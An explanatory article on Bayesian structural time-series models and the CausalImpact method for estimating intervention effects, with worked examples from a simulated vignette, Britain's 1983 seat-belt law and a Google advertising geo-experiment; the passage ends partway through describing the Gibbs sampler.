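# Bayesian structural time series for estimating the effect of an intervention

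## Forecasting what would have happened without an intervention

A Bayesian structural time-series (BSTS) model forecasts a series of measurements made at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales. Analysts use it to estimate the effect of an intervention, meaning an event with a known start date, such as an advertising campaign, a new law or a price cut. They fit the model to measurements from before the event, then forecast how the series would have continued without it. The estimated effect is the difference between that forecast and what actually happened. The method is meant for cases where nobody could run a randomised experiment, often because the event reached a whole country or firm at once. Statisticians have studied interventions in time series since at least the 1970s, but this version was developed at Google. *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series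 Models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) sets out the theory. The accompanying open-source R package, CausalImpact, came out in September 2014 (Google, *CausalImpact*, 2014).

A shop that runs a campaign may sell more in the month after it than in the month before. The difference between the two months' average daily sales includes the effect of everything that changed between them, not only the campaign. If sales were already growing by one unit a day, average daily sales would be thirty units higher in the thirty days after any date than in the thirty days before it. Seasons cause the same problem, since a toy shop that advertises in late November will sell more in December even if nobody notices the advertisements. Ryan (2026), in *Interrupted Time Series Analysis for Quality Improvement Projects*, makes the same point about clinics and hospitals, where staff changes, new policies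 and epidemics can each make a project look as if it worked.

Allowing for a trend helps, but the estimated effect then depends on which trend the analyst assumes. Ryan reanalysed Borde and colleagues' study of an emergency department that tried to get its doctors to prescribe narrower-spectrum antibiotics. Borde's group assumed a straight trend line with the same slope before and after the intervention began, and found an abrupt jump in the use of the preferred drugs. When Ryan let the slope change at that date, the jump disappeared, and use instead declined slowly before the intervention and rose after it. With curved trends, the turn from decline to rise began a year before the intervention, too early for the intervention to have caused it.

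The estimated effect of an intervention depends on what the series would have done without it. These unobserved values are the counterfactual, which a BSTS analysis tries to predict. The analysis divides the data into a pre-period, before the intervention, and a post-period after it. The information Brodersen and colleagues use includes the target's own behaviour in the pre-period and a set of control series, which are related series that the intervention did not affect, such as sales of the same product in a region without the campaign. The model writes the target as a sum of unobserved parts (a level, a slope, a seasonal part and a part that follows the controls) plus noise.

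The remaining kind of information is the prior, which is the analyst's beliefs about the model's parameters before seeing the data, expressed as probabilities. For example, the analyst may believe that the underlying level of a steady series changes little from one day to the next. The software updates these probabilities with the data and samples from the result. Each sample, or posterior draw, contains a full set of parameters and a full forecast for the post-period, and sets that are more probable given the data appear more often. CausalImpact takes 1,000 draws by default. To get a 95% credible interval for a quantity, the analyst computes the quantity in every draw and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values. Given the model and the data, the quantity has a 95% probability of lying in the remaining range.

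### A simulated example with a known answer

The package's vignette, a worked introduction published on CRAN as *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, applies the method to simulated data. The code generates a slowly wandering control series, x1, with 100 points, and sets the target y to 1.2 times x1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It then adds 10 to y from point 71 onwards, so the true effect is 10 at each of the last thirty points, or 300 in total.

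The first step is to fit the model to points 1 to 70 only, the period before the intervention. If the fit included the lifted values of y, the model would treat the lift as part of the series' normal behaviour. The fitted model estimates that y moves with the control x1 at a ratio of about 1.2, which helps explain changes in y unrelated to the intervention. For example, y drops from 106.2 to 101.3 between the fourth and fifth points, well before the intervention. The control drops by 2.2 at the same time, which at a ratio of 1.2 accounts for a little over half of the fall.

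Next the model forecasts y for points 71 to 100. It does not extrapolate blindly, since x1 goes on being observed throughout the post-period, and each forecast follows wherever x1 went. Then the package subtracts the forecasts from the observed values. Its printed output, next to the truth, is this:

| | Average per point | Total over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 117 | 3,511 |
| Forecast without the intervention | 107 [106, 107] | 3,196 [3,176, 3,217] |
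| Estimated effect | 11 [9.8, 11] | 315 [294.5, 336] |
| True effect | 10 | 300 |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals. The average effect of 11 is a rounded 10.5, which is 315 divided by 30. The estimate is therefore 5% too high, and the interval for the total contains the true 300. (Anyone who follows the vignette itself will find averages of 99 and 89 in the text below the table. They do not match the table or the printed data, and look like leftovers from an earlier run.)

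The simulation is built so that the lift does not affect the control and the control's relation to y never changes. The example therefore shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

### From forecasts to effects

The last step is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a shop sells 110, 112 and 111 units on the three days after a campaign starts, and the model returns just three posterior draws of the counterfactual:

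| Draw | Counterfactual sales | Pointwise effects | Cumulative effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 102 | 10, 11, 9 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 98, 97, 96 | 12, 15, 15 | 42 | 14 |
| 3 | 103, 105, 107 | 7, 7, 4 | 18 | 6 |

The pointwise effect is the observed value minus the counterfactual on a single day. The cumulative effect adds up the pointwise effects from the start of the post-period to a given day, and the average effect divides that sum by the number of days. In symbols, if the pre-period ends on day $n$, $y_t$ is the observed value on day $t$ and $\tilde{y}_t$ is the counterfactual value in one draw, the three effects up to day $t$ are

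$$\phi_t = y_t - \tilde{y}_t, \qquad \sum_{s=n+1}^{t} \phi_s, \qquad \frac{1}{t-n}\sum_{s=n+1}^{t} \phi_s .$$

The observed sales are the same in every row, so all the uncertainty in the estimated effect comes from the counterfactual. The cumulative effect averages 30 across the three draws and ranges from 18 to 42.

Each total adds up the daily forecasts from a single draw, because forecast errors tend to persist. If the model has the level of the series wrong on Monday, it will probably have it wrong in the same direction on Tuesday. Draw 2, for example, has low sales on day one and still lower sales on days two and three, while draw 3 starts high and climbs. If an analyst instead picked each day's forecast from a draw at random, there would be 27 possible combinations, of which only one gives 42 and only one gives 18. Most of the others mix high and low days, so the errors partly cancel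 and the standard deviation of the total falls from 9.8 to 5.9, making the total look much more precise than the model warrants. Adding up the ends of the daily intervals usually makes the interval for the total too wide, because it treats every day's error as extreme in the same direction at once.

If the errors in the vignette's thirty forecasts were independent, each with the noise's standard deviation of 1, their total would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). The package prints 10.74, nearly twice that, because a small error in the estimated level or in the ratio to x1 shifts all thirty forecasts in the same direction. Brodersen and colleagues accordingly define the forecast as one joint distribution over all the post-period days, and they say this is crucial for the cumulative effect in particular.

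Ordinary forecasters face the same problem when they want a total. The OTexts textbook page *Prediction intervals for aggregates* simulates 10,000 six-month paths of Australian gas demand and sums each path. The mean total is 281.7, almost exactly the sum of the six monthly forecasts (281.8), so averages can be added month by month. The 95% interval for the total, 254.1 to 311.4, has to be calculated from the path totals.

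Adding up the daily effects gives a meaningful total only for some series. Daily sales are a flow, in which each day's figure counts new events, so thirty days of extra sales add up to a number of extra sales. The number of subscribers is a stock, a quantity measured at a moment. If a campaign wins 100 subscribers on its first day and they all stay, the gap between observed and counterfactual is 100 on each of the next thirty days, and the cumulative effect is 3,000, though the campaign won 100 people. For a stock, the average effect, here 100, is the one to report. Giudice, Geneletti and Kalogeropoulos (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccination in the United Kingdom*, follow this rule in a study of Britain's fast vaccination programme, summing the effect on deaths and averaging the effect on the reproduction rate (the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect).

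One weakness of the average effect is that it depends on where the analyst ends the post-period. Brodersen and colleagues describe an effect that grows at first and then dies away. As the post-period lengthens, the expected cumulative effect approaches the true total, while the average approaches zero. The intervals also keep widening, so a long post-period can hide an effect that was clear in the early weeks.

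### Four assumptions

To interpret the difference between the observed and forecast values as the effect of the intervention, an analyst has to assume that the intervention did not affect the control series, that the relation between the control series and the target stayed stable, that nothing else affected the target at the same time, and that nobody changed their behavior in anticipation of the intervention.

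If the intervention also affects a control, it biases the estimate in a predictable direction. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of an American advertising campaign that spills over into Canada or the United Kingdom. If Canadian sales serve as a control and the campaign raises them too, the forecast for America comes out too high and the estimated effect too small. In the vignette's series, had the intervention also raised x1 by 5, the forecast for y would have risen by 1.2 × 5 = 6, and the estimate would have fallen from about 10 to about 4. Had it lowered x1 by 5, say by drawing customers away from the control region, the estimate would have grown to about 16. In that case, even an intervention with no effect on y would appear to raise it by 6.

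Unaffected controls can be hard to find. Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli (2021), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention in a Time Series Setting*, studied an Italian supermarket chain whose Florence branch permanently cut the prices of 707 store-brand products on 4 October 2018. They forecast with ARIMA, an older family of time-series models, but followed the same steps of fitting on the pre-period, forecasting and subtracting. The cut covered at least one product in every category, so it affected every product in the shop directly or indirectly, and none could serve as a control. The price of the discounted goods is an obvious predictor of sales, but the intervention had changed it, so Menchetti and colleagues held it at its value on the day before the cut.

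Even if the intervention doesn't affect a control, the control can stop tracking the target. In the vignette, x1 averages about 89 over the post-period. If the ratio of y to x1 had fallen from 1.2 to 1.1 at point 71, y would have dropped by about 9 units for reasons unrelated to the intervention, and the model would have estimated an effect of about 1 instead of 10. CausalImpact has an option that lets the ratio change over time, though CRAN's vignette warns that combining it with a moving level often gives the model too much freedom. The vignette also recommends running the analysis with an earlier, made-up intervention date to see whether it finds an effect where none can exist. This placebo test can reveal that a model forecasts badly, but it cannot show that a relation that held throughout the pre-period continued to hold afterwards.

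No statistical check can establish whether something else happened at the same time as the intervention. If the other event also affects the controls, as when a recession lowers sales in every region, the forecast reflects it, but an event that affects only the target can bias the estimate. During its early vaccination drive, Britain also relaxed restrictions sooner than many comparable European countries, so Giudice and colleagues say they estimate the effect of the whole "vaccination-policy transition", of which vaccination is one part. The reason for an intervention can also introduce another possible cause. Menchetti and colleagues point out that if the Florence supermarket had cut its prices to keep a competitor from opening nearby, nobody could tell whether sales rose because of the lower prices or because the competitor stayed away.

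If people expect an intervention, they may change their behavior before it starts, which biases the forecast. The Florence chain did not advertise its price cut beforehand. If it had, some shoppers would have waited to buy, and sales just before the cut would have fallen. A model fitted to those days would have forecast sales too low and overstated the effect of the cut. People usually know about public policies in advance, so analysts studying them usually have to argue that the notice made no difference. Giudice and colleagues concede that governments announced their vaccination campaigns ahead of time, and rely on the lack of clear evidence that deaths or transmission changed in anticipation.

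A regression discontinuity design (RD) needs no long forecast. It applies where a rule gives a treatment to everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, such as a scholarship for every student with 80 marks or more, and it compares those just above the cut-off with those just below. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) stresses that the estimated effect is local to the cut-off. In regression discontinuity in time (RDiT), the cut-off is a date, and the days just before an intervention are used to estimate what the days just after it would have been like without it.

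## Forecasting from trend and season after Britain's 1983 seat-belt law

The vignette's forecast relied on a control series, but some interventions leave no good control. On 31 January 1983 Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers of cars and light vans. The law applied nationwide, so no region could serve as a comparison. It did not cover cyclists, pedestrians or rear-seat passengers, but critics argued that it put them in greater danger, so they were doubtful controls too. Analysts had to predict casualties mainly from the trend and seasonal pattern of the casualty series themselves.

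Parliament had passed the law for a three-year trial. In March 1985, a transport minister announced that she had invited James Durbin and Andrew Harvey of the London School of Economics to assess the evidence independently (Hansard, 1985). They published their analysis, *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, as a case study in structural time-series modelling (Harvey and Durbin, 1986).

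The version of their monthly data included with the software R runs from January 1969 to December 1984, with 169 months before the law and 23 after. R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* lists casualties among drivers, passengers and van drivers, and two variables that might explain changes in them, the distance driven and the price of petrol. In an average month about 1,670 car drivers died or suffered serious injuries, and about 123 of them died.

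These figures varied a great deal for reasons unrelated to the law. In *Estimating Intervention Effects using Baysian Models in R*, the blogger harlecin (2018) fitted an ordinary regression to drivers' deaths per kilometre, with a separate term for each month. The monthly terms imply that deaths per kilometre are normally about 28% lower in February to April than in November to January. Anyone who compared the three months after the law with the three months before would have credited the law with that seasonal fall.

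The oil crisis also affected drivers' casualties. *fastcpd* (2024), which introduces software for finding abrupt changes in a series, reports two such changes in these data. One may reflect the seat-belt law. For the other, the paper suggests the 1973–74 rule that made helmets compulsory for motorcyclists, but that rule is unlikely to have protected car drivers. It also suggests the oil crisis of the same years, which is a better candidate because the relation between casualties and distance driven changed around April 1974. A model of these data therefore needs a level that can change over time, a seasonal pattern and some measure of how much people drive.

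### A model built from parts

For the seat-belt data, the structural model's sum of parts can take this form:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \gamma_t + \beta x_t + \lambda w_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of casualties in month $t$, $\mu_t$ is the level, $\gamma_t$ is the seasonal effect, $x_t$ is the petrol price and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The variable $w_t$ is 0 before February 1983 and 1 from then on, so $\lambda$ measures a lasting change in $y_t$ that begins with the law. Because $y_t$ is a logarithm, $\lambda = -0.26$ would mean that the law multiplied casualties by $e^{-0.26} = 0.77$, a fall of 23%.

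The equation for $y_t$, called the observation equation, connects the measured series to its unobserved parts. The equation for $\mu_{t+1}$ is a state equation, which describes how an unobserved part changes from one period to the next. Here the level takes a small random step, $\eta_t$, each month. Statisticians call this a local level, and the standard deviation of its steps is the drift.

The seasonal part has its own state equation. With $S$ seasons in a cycle, Brodersen and colleagues give it as

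$$\gamma_{t+1} = -\sum_{s=0}^{S-2} \gamma_{t-s} + \eta_{\gamma,t}$$

With quarterly data, if the last three effects were −4 in spring, −10 in summer and +3 in autumn, the model's forecast for winter is +11, which brings the year's total to zero. The random term $\eta_{\gamma,t}$ lets the pattern change gradually, so the effects sum to about zero, not exactly zero. Without a constraint like this on the sum, one could add 5 to every seasonal effect, subtract 5 from the level and fit the data equally well. A monthly model needs the last eleven effects. Daily data may need two cycles, one for the days of the week and one for the 52 weeks of the year.

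Peng and Aston (2007), in *The SSM Toolbox for Matlab*, fit the same data with a local level, a season, the petrol price and a step for the law. They estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Harvey and Durbin's analysis was not Bayesian either. It estimated the law's effect as a coefficient like $\lambda$, using data from before and after the law took effect. A BSTS analysis would drop the term $\lambda w_t$ and fit the rest of the model only to the 169 months before the law.

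### What Harvey and Durbin estimated

Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter from a textbook on traffic safety, gives their estimates for deaths alone and for deaths and serious injuries together:

| Road users | Killed or seriously injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | −23% | −18% |
| Front-seat passengers | −30% | −25% |
| Rear-seat passengers | +3% | +27% |
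| Pedestrians | −0.5% | +8% |
| Cyclists | +5% | +13% |

The law also covered light vans, and Blakemore's *Trial Goes Full Circle* quotes estimates that deaths and serious injuries fell by 20% among van drivers and 22% among van passengers. Among people the law did not cover, no change in combined deaths and serious injuries was statistically significant. For deaths alone, the rise among rear-seat passengers was highly significant, and the rises among pedestrians and cyclists were of borderline significance.

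For car drivers and front-seat passengers together, the estimates average about 20% fewer deaths. Cruder calculations give similar results. Deaths in the eleven months after the law were 23% lower than in the eleven months before. The fall can also be calculated from belt use and how well belts protect people. The textbook estimates that a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by about 41%. The law raised belt use from about 40% to 90%, and after allowing for cautious drivers buckling up first, its formula gives a 26% fall. But observers counted belts only in the daytime, and people wear them less at night. If true use was a fifth lower both before and after the law, the same formula gives a fall of about 17%.

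Some people also started wearing belts before the law required it, so the plain count leaves out January 1983. This anticipation problem, described in the previous section, makes the estimated step slightly too small.

Researchers who could compare regions also found a benefit to people who wore belts. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia find 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants in American states that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. This effect is smaller than Britain's, which is unsurprising because the first American laws typically raised belt use only from about 16% to 45%.

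### The disputed rise in other deaths

John Adams, a geographer at University College London, argued that people who feel safer take more risks, so belted drivers endanger others. In *Myth Inflation*, he traces his published evidence to a 1982 article. In January 1986 MPs debated whether to make the law permanent, and both sides cited Harvey and Durbin. According to Hansard's *Seat Belts*, opponents quoted their finding that about 40% more cyclists had died in accidents with cars, and their admission that the rise in rear-seat deaths was "an unexplained mystery, at least until more evidence is available".

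Much of the argument was over which figures to trust. Deaths are easy to count accurately, but there are so few that their number varies a lot by chance. Serious injuries are far more numerous, but one MP cited the British Medical Association's evidence that the category ranged from a broken finger to total paralysis, and that most injuries to cyclists went unreported. Adams relied on deaths. Harvey and Durbin gave more weight to the combined figure for deaths and serious injuries. They were reluctant to blame worse driving because it should have raised serious injuries as well, and they found no such rise.

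Another explanation for the rear-seat deaths is that people who disliked belts moved to the back, where they did not have to wear one. Science Serving Society attributes part of the rise to this. If the number of severe crashes had risen by 27% while driver deaths fell by 18%, drivers' risk of death per crash would have fallen by 35%. For the change in belt use to produce that drop, belts would have to prevent about 55% of deaths among their wearers (ignoring differences between cautious and careless drivers), well above the 41% measured in crashes. But people moving to the back should also have raised serious injuries there, and those barely changed, so this explanation fits the combined figure no better than careless driving does.

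In a House of Lords exchange reported by Hansard (1985), Lord Monson said that belted motorists had killed or seriously injured 18.4% more cyclists and 6.3% more pedestrians since the law. The government replied that car traffic was growing faster than other traffic, so cars would have hit a growing share of the victims anyway. Monson compared the periods before and after the law without a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, so his figures could not separate the effect of the law from that of traffic growth.

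The opponents also pointed to another possible cause of the fall in drivers' deaths. In 1983 the police got new breath-testing machines and prosecuted more drunk drivers. Deaths between 10 pm and 4 am fell by 23%, compared with 3% at other times. The minister answered that deaths started to fall in February, when the seat-belt law took effect, and that the machines arrived only in May. The law was therefore in force without the machines for only three months, and a single step estimated over 23 months includes twenty months when both were in use. The timing gives the minister some support, but no model of the monthly totals could settle the matter.

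Ministers claimed that the law saved a net 450 to 500 lives a year, or at least 200 if it had caused all the extra deaths among other road users. MPs voted by 217 to 25 to keep the law. There was good evidence that it had protected people who wore belts, including the plain count, the calculation from belt use and the time-series model. It remained unclear whether the law had harmed anyone else.

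Road users not covered by the law would have been risky controls for the same reason. If an analyst had predicted drivers' deaths in proportion to rear-seat deaths, which rose 27%, the estimated reduction would have been 35% instead of 18%.

### The Kalman filter for a moving level

A change of 8 or 13% is more surprising when the drift is small, because the series then moves less by itself. This is easiest to see in a local level model with no season or explanatory variables, $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the drift is 0.1, so the level's steps have variance $q = 0.01$.

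The Kalman filter is a set of formulas that updates the estimate of the level each time a new observation arrives. Let $a_t$ be the forecast of the level just before observation $t$, and $P_t$ the variance of that forecast's error. For this model, the general formulas that Peng and Aston give reduce to

$$K_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + 1}, \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + K_t\,(y_t - a_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = P_t(1 - K_t) + q .$$

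The filter forecasts the observation, looks at the error and moves the level by a fraction $K_t$ of that error. The fraction is large when the level is uncertain compared with the noise. Learning from the observation reduces the uncertainty, and the level's next random step then adds $q$ to it. Starting with no knowledge of the level, four observations give:

| Observation | Value | Forecast | Forecast's standard deviation | Weight $K_t$ | New estimate of level |
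|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | none | 1.00 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 102 | 100.00 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 101.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 101.00 | 1.23 | 0.34 | 100.66 |
| 4 | 101 | 100.66 | 1.16 | 0.26 | 100.75 |

If the level never moved, the weight on each new observation would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the estimate would be the plain average of all observations so far. With a drift of 0.1, the weights start almost the same but eventually stop falling. The tenth weight is 0.126, compared with 0.1 for a plain average, and the twentieth is 0.099, compared with 0.05.

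To find where the weight settles, set $P_{t+1} = P_t = P$. The formulas then give $P^2 = q(P + 1)$, so

$$P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2} = \frac{0.01 + \sqrt{0.0401}}{2} \approx 0.105, \qquad K = \frac{0.105}{1.105} \approx 0.095 .$$

In the long run, each new observation moves the estimated level by about 9.5% of the forecast error. Older observations lose the same percentage of their weight at every step, so the latest seven have about half the weight. With a drift of 0.2, that percentage rises to 18%, and the latest three or four observations have about half the weight.

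### Why intervals widen with the horizon

After the intervention, a forecast from trend and season alone has no new observations to correct it. The filter's last estimate of the level becomes the forecast for every later period, while the real level goes on moving. For a forecast $h$ steps ahead, the variance of the error is

$$1 + P + (h-1)\,q .$$

The 1 is the noise in the observation being forecast, $P$ is the uncertainty about where the level stands at the first forecast step, and each further step adds $q$. One step ahead the variance is 1.105, a standard deviation of 1.05. Thirty steps ahead it is 1 + 0.105 + 0.29 = 1.395, a standard deviation of 1.18. The same formula gives the standard deviations for other drifts, assuming a long pre-period:

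| Drift | 1 step | 7 steps | 30 steps | 90 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.54 | 2.19 |

Doubling the drift makes little difference a day ahead, but at thirty steps it quadruples the variance from the level's steps, from 0.29 to 1.16. This accounts for most of the increase from 1.18 to 1.54.

The drift matters even more for totals, because errors in the level persist. With a drift of 0.1, the error in a thirty-step total has a standard deviation of 14.5, compared with 6.1 if the thirty errors were independent. With a drift of 0.2, the standard deviation is 23.9, or 0.80 per step, so an average effect of 1 would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

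Commenting on a study of American speed limits in *Assessing the Impact of Speed-Limit Increases on Fatal Interstate Crashes*, Harvey warned that fixed trends rarely suit economic and social series and can mislead people about interventions. A structural model can test whether a trend is fixed, because a fixed trend is a moving one whose random steps have zero variance. Suppose an analyst compares the average of 100 observations before an event with the average of 30 after it. The observation noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the level moves in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who assumes a fixed level would calculate a standard deviation of 0.21 for the difference between the averages, when the true figure is 0.69, and so would often find an effect where there was none.

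In practice the drift is unknown. Maximum likelihood gives a single estimate, which forecasts usually treat as exact. In a BSTS model each posterior draw has its own drift, so the forecasts include the uncertainty about it. If drifts of 0.1 and 0.2 were equally probable given the data, the thirty-step forecast would have a standard deviation of 1.37, compared with 1.18 if the drift were fixed at 0.1.

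### Trends for short and long horizons

A local level model forecasts a flat line, so it is a poor choice for a steadily rising or falling series. In harlecin's regression, drivers' deaths per kilometre fell by about 0.34% a month over the whole period, apart from the law's effect. A flat forecast over the 23 months after the law would miss this decline, which averages about 4% over those months, and the analyst would wrongly credit the law with it.

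The local linear trend adds a slope, $\delta_t$, which also moves at random:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \delta_t + \eta_{\mu,t}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta_{\delta,t} .$$

Brodersen and colleagues recommend the local linear trend for short horizons, because it adapts quickly to recent changes, but warn that its intervals can become implausibly wide over long ones. The intervals widen so much because a change in the level adds to the error once, whereas a change in the slope adds to it again in every later period. If changes in the level have a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, and changes in the slope only 0.01, then by thirty periods ahead the level has added 0.29 to the forecast variance and the slope 0.77. By ninety periods the figures are 0.89 and 23. Any error in the slope at the start of the forecast adds further error, in proportion to the number of periods.

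For longer horizons they describe a variant in which the slope returns to a long-run value, $D$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = D + \rho\,(\delta_t - D) + \eta_{\delta,t}, \qquad |\rho| < 1 .$$

Suppose a series has lately grown by 1 unit a day, its long-run growth is 0.2 a day, and $\rho$ is 0.8. The gap between the two rates shrinks by a fifth each day. Over thirty days the local linear trend forecasts growth of 30 units, while the variant forecasts 10. A random change in the slope also fades, so it can shift the level by at most five times its size. In the earlier ninety-step example, the slope's contribution to the forecast variance falls from 23 to under 0.25, provided that the pre-period is long enough to estimate the long-run growth rate $D$ precisely. If the series has entered a period of faster growth, the variant will forecast too low and overstate the effect of the intervention.

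The choice of trend model hardly matters over a few days unless the recent slope is steep, but over several months it can matter more than anything else in the model. An analyst without control series can do little to check that choice except forecast earlier stretches of the same data.

### Estimating the effect inside the model or from a forecast

Harvey and Durbin's approach gains precision by assuming the shape of the effect. In the local-level example with a drift of 0.1 and long series on both sides, the estimated step has a standard deviation of 0.45, and lengthening the post-period doesn't change it. The standard deviation of the average effect estimated from a forecast rises from 0.48 over thirty steps to 0.64 over ninety, because the forecast gets worse and isn't corrected with post-period data.

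The step estimate is more precise because it draws mostly on observations close to the intervention, with about half the weight on the seven observations on either side. In this it somewhat resembles the comparison in RDiT. If an effect builds up slowly, however, the model will attribute much of the later change to movement in the level and estimate too small a step. A forecast from the pre-period doesn't assume that the effect is immediate and constant, and the monthly gaps between observed and forecast values show whether it grew, held or faded.

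A forecast is still unreliable if the intervention affects its predictors. harlecin also ran CausalImpact on drivers' deaths, with distance driven, the petrol price and the number of drivers killed or seriously injured as controls. That last number includes the deaths themselves, and the law reduced it. The package forecast 95 deaths a month without the law, against an actual average of 100, so it estimated that the law had *raised* deaths by 5.5%, with an interval from −1.7% to 12%. harlecin misread this as confirmation that the law saved drivers' lives.

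The result is about what Harvey and Durbin's figures would predict for this faulty comparison. They estimated that drivers' deaths fell by 18% while deaths and serious injuries together fell by 23%. Relative to the combined figure, deaths therefore rose by 0.82/0.77 − 1, or 6.5%. The package had estimated this relative change, which doesn't show whether belts save lives.

Harvey later worked with control series. In *Cointegration and control*, Harvey and Thiele (2021) argue that modelling the target and its controls jointly can improve on comparing the target with a weighted average of controls, and makes the assumptions easier to test. In *When are time series predictions causal?*, Carlson and Shephard (2026) describe synthetic control, which predicts the target from a weighted combination of untreated units, as an enriched version of what Harvey and Durbin attempted with a single series.

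## Control series in a Google advertising campaign, checked against a randomised experiment

Unlike the analysts of Britain's seat-belt law, Brodersen and colleagues had both good control series and an experimental benchmark when they analysed an advertising campaign. For six consecutive weeks, an advertiser showed product ads beside Google's search results for certain keywords in 95 of 190 American market areas. The experimenters ranked the areas by offline sales, grouped them into pairs, and randomly chose one area from each pair to get the ads.

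The areas that saw the ads were chosen at random, so the other 95 show what would have happened without ads, apart from random differences. An analyst can therefore estimate the effect by comparing the two groups, without a forecast. Brodersen and colleagues used that comparison as a benchmark. They summed the 95 treated areas into one series, as if the advertiser had run ads in a single region, and checked whether a BSTS model would give the same estimate.

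The outcome was the number of visits to the advertiser's website from Google's results page, including organic clicks, on ordinary search results, and paid clicks, on the ads. There were no paid clicks before the campaign, but not all of those during it were additional visits, because some people who click on an ad would otherwise have clicked on the free result. Vaver and Koehler measured this in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, probably in the same experiment, since Brodersen and colleagues refer readers to them for details of the data. The advertiser paid $2.40 per paid click but $3 per additional visit, so only 80% of the paid clicks were additional visits, and counting them all would have overstated the effect by a quarter.

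### Fixed and moving coefficients

The controls enter the model through a regression, which multiplies each control series by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \beta_j\, x_{j,t}$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is the value of control $j$ on day $t$, and $J$ is the number of controls. A static coefficient keeps the same value throughout. A dynamic coefficient takes a random step each day, just as a local level does:

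$$\beta_{j,t+1} = \beta_{j,t} + \eta_{\beta,j,t}$$

Forecast uncertainty grows faster with a time-varying coefficient than with a static one. Suppose a control area gets about 1,000 clicks a day and its coefficient takes daily steps with a standard deviation of 0.01. By the end of a six-week campaign, the coefficient has taken 42 steps with no new data on the target to correct it, so its standard deviation has grown to about 0.065 (0.01 × √42). That alone gives the day's forecast an error with a standard deviation of about 65 clicks. A static coefficient contributes only the error in its original estimate, which does not grow with time.

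Brodersen and colleagues favour static coefficients when the relation between target and controls was stable in the past, and dynamic ones when they expect it to change. Static coefficients are also faster to compute, because the time needed to sample the unobserved parts of the model grows with the square of their number. A model with a local level and 100 static coefficients has two such parts, because the whole regression counts as one. With 100 dynamic coefficients it has 101, so this step takes roughly 2,500 times as long.

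The model for the campaign had a local level and static coefficients, with no slope or seasonal component. The researchers expected the controls, which came from the same experiment, to account for any trend or seasonality in the treated areas.

### Choosing controls with a spike-and-slab prior

Each of the 95 areas without ads is a candidate control. An ordinary regression with nearly as many controls as days in the pre-period can fit the pre-period almost perfectly and still forecast badly, because it has fitted the noise. Picking a few controls by hand avoids this but makes the result depend on which ones are picked.

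The model instead uses a spike-and-slab prior. For each control, the prior puts some probability on a coefficient of exactly zero (the spike), which leaves the control out. The rest of the probability goes to a wide normal distribution of possible values (the slab). To set the probability of inclusion, the analyst guesses how many controls the model will need, $M$, and divides by the number of candidates:

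$$\pi = \frac{M}{J}$$

Brodersen and colleagues chose $M = 3$, which would give each control a prior inclusion probability of 0.3 with 10 candidates and 0.03 with 100. The number of controls included can still vary. With 10 candidates, the prior probability is 27% for exactly three controls and 3% for none. An analyst who is sure that a control should be included or excluded can set its probability to 1 or 0.

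The pre-period data then raise or lower these probabilities. The general formula in the paper involves all the controls at once, but it becomes simple for one candidate considered alone. If the pre-period has $n$ days, the control explains a share $R^2$ of the target's variation around its level, and the prior on the noise carries almost no weight, the odds of including the control are approximately

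$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}} \times \left(1 - \frac{n}{n+1}R^2\right)^{-(n-1)/2}$$

The first factor is the prior odds. The second is a penalty for adding a coefficient whose value the analyst did not know in advance. The third grows quickly as the control explains more. For a pre-period of 99 days, the formula gives these probabilities of inclusion:

| Share of variation explained | 10 candidates ($\pi$ = 0.3) | 100 candidates ($\pi$ = 0.03) |
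|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 34% | 4% |
| 10% | 88% | 34% |
| 15% | 99% | 89% |

A control series needs stronger evidence when there are more candidates, because one of them is more likely to fit well by luck. The best of 100 unrelated series will typically explain about 7% of the variation over 99 days. That series would have a 59% chance of inclusion at a prior probability of 0.3, but only a 9% chance at 0.03.

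The slab is normally centred on zero, so it pulls the coefficients of the included controls towards zero. By default it has about the weight of a single observation, so the pull is slight. In the vignette's example, with 70 points before the intervention, it would move an estimated ratio of 1.2 to about 1.18. In a separate prior on the noise, Brodersen and colleagues expected the controls to explain 80% of the variance in clicks, and gave that guess the weight of 50 observations.

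### Sampling the level and the parameters in turn

If the path of the level were known, estimating the coefficients would be a regression problem. If the coefficients were known, the Kalman filter could deal with the level. Neither is known, so the software alternates between them, in a procedure called a Gibbs sampler. One round has four steps:

1. Keep the current coefficients, drift and noise fixed. Subtract the controls' contribution from the target, and draw one complete path of the level through the pre-period, using the Kalman filter and then a backward pass over the same data.
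2. Keep that path fixed, and draw a new drift from the size of its steps.
3. Subtract the path from the target. Go through the controls one at a time, and draw whether each is in or out, given which of the others are in at that moment.
4. Draw a new noise variance, and then new coefficients for the controls that are in.

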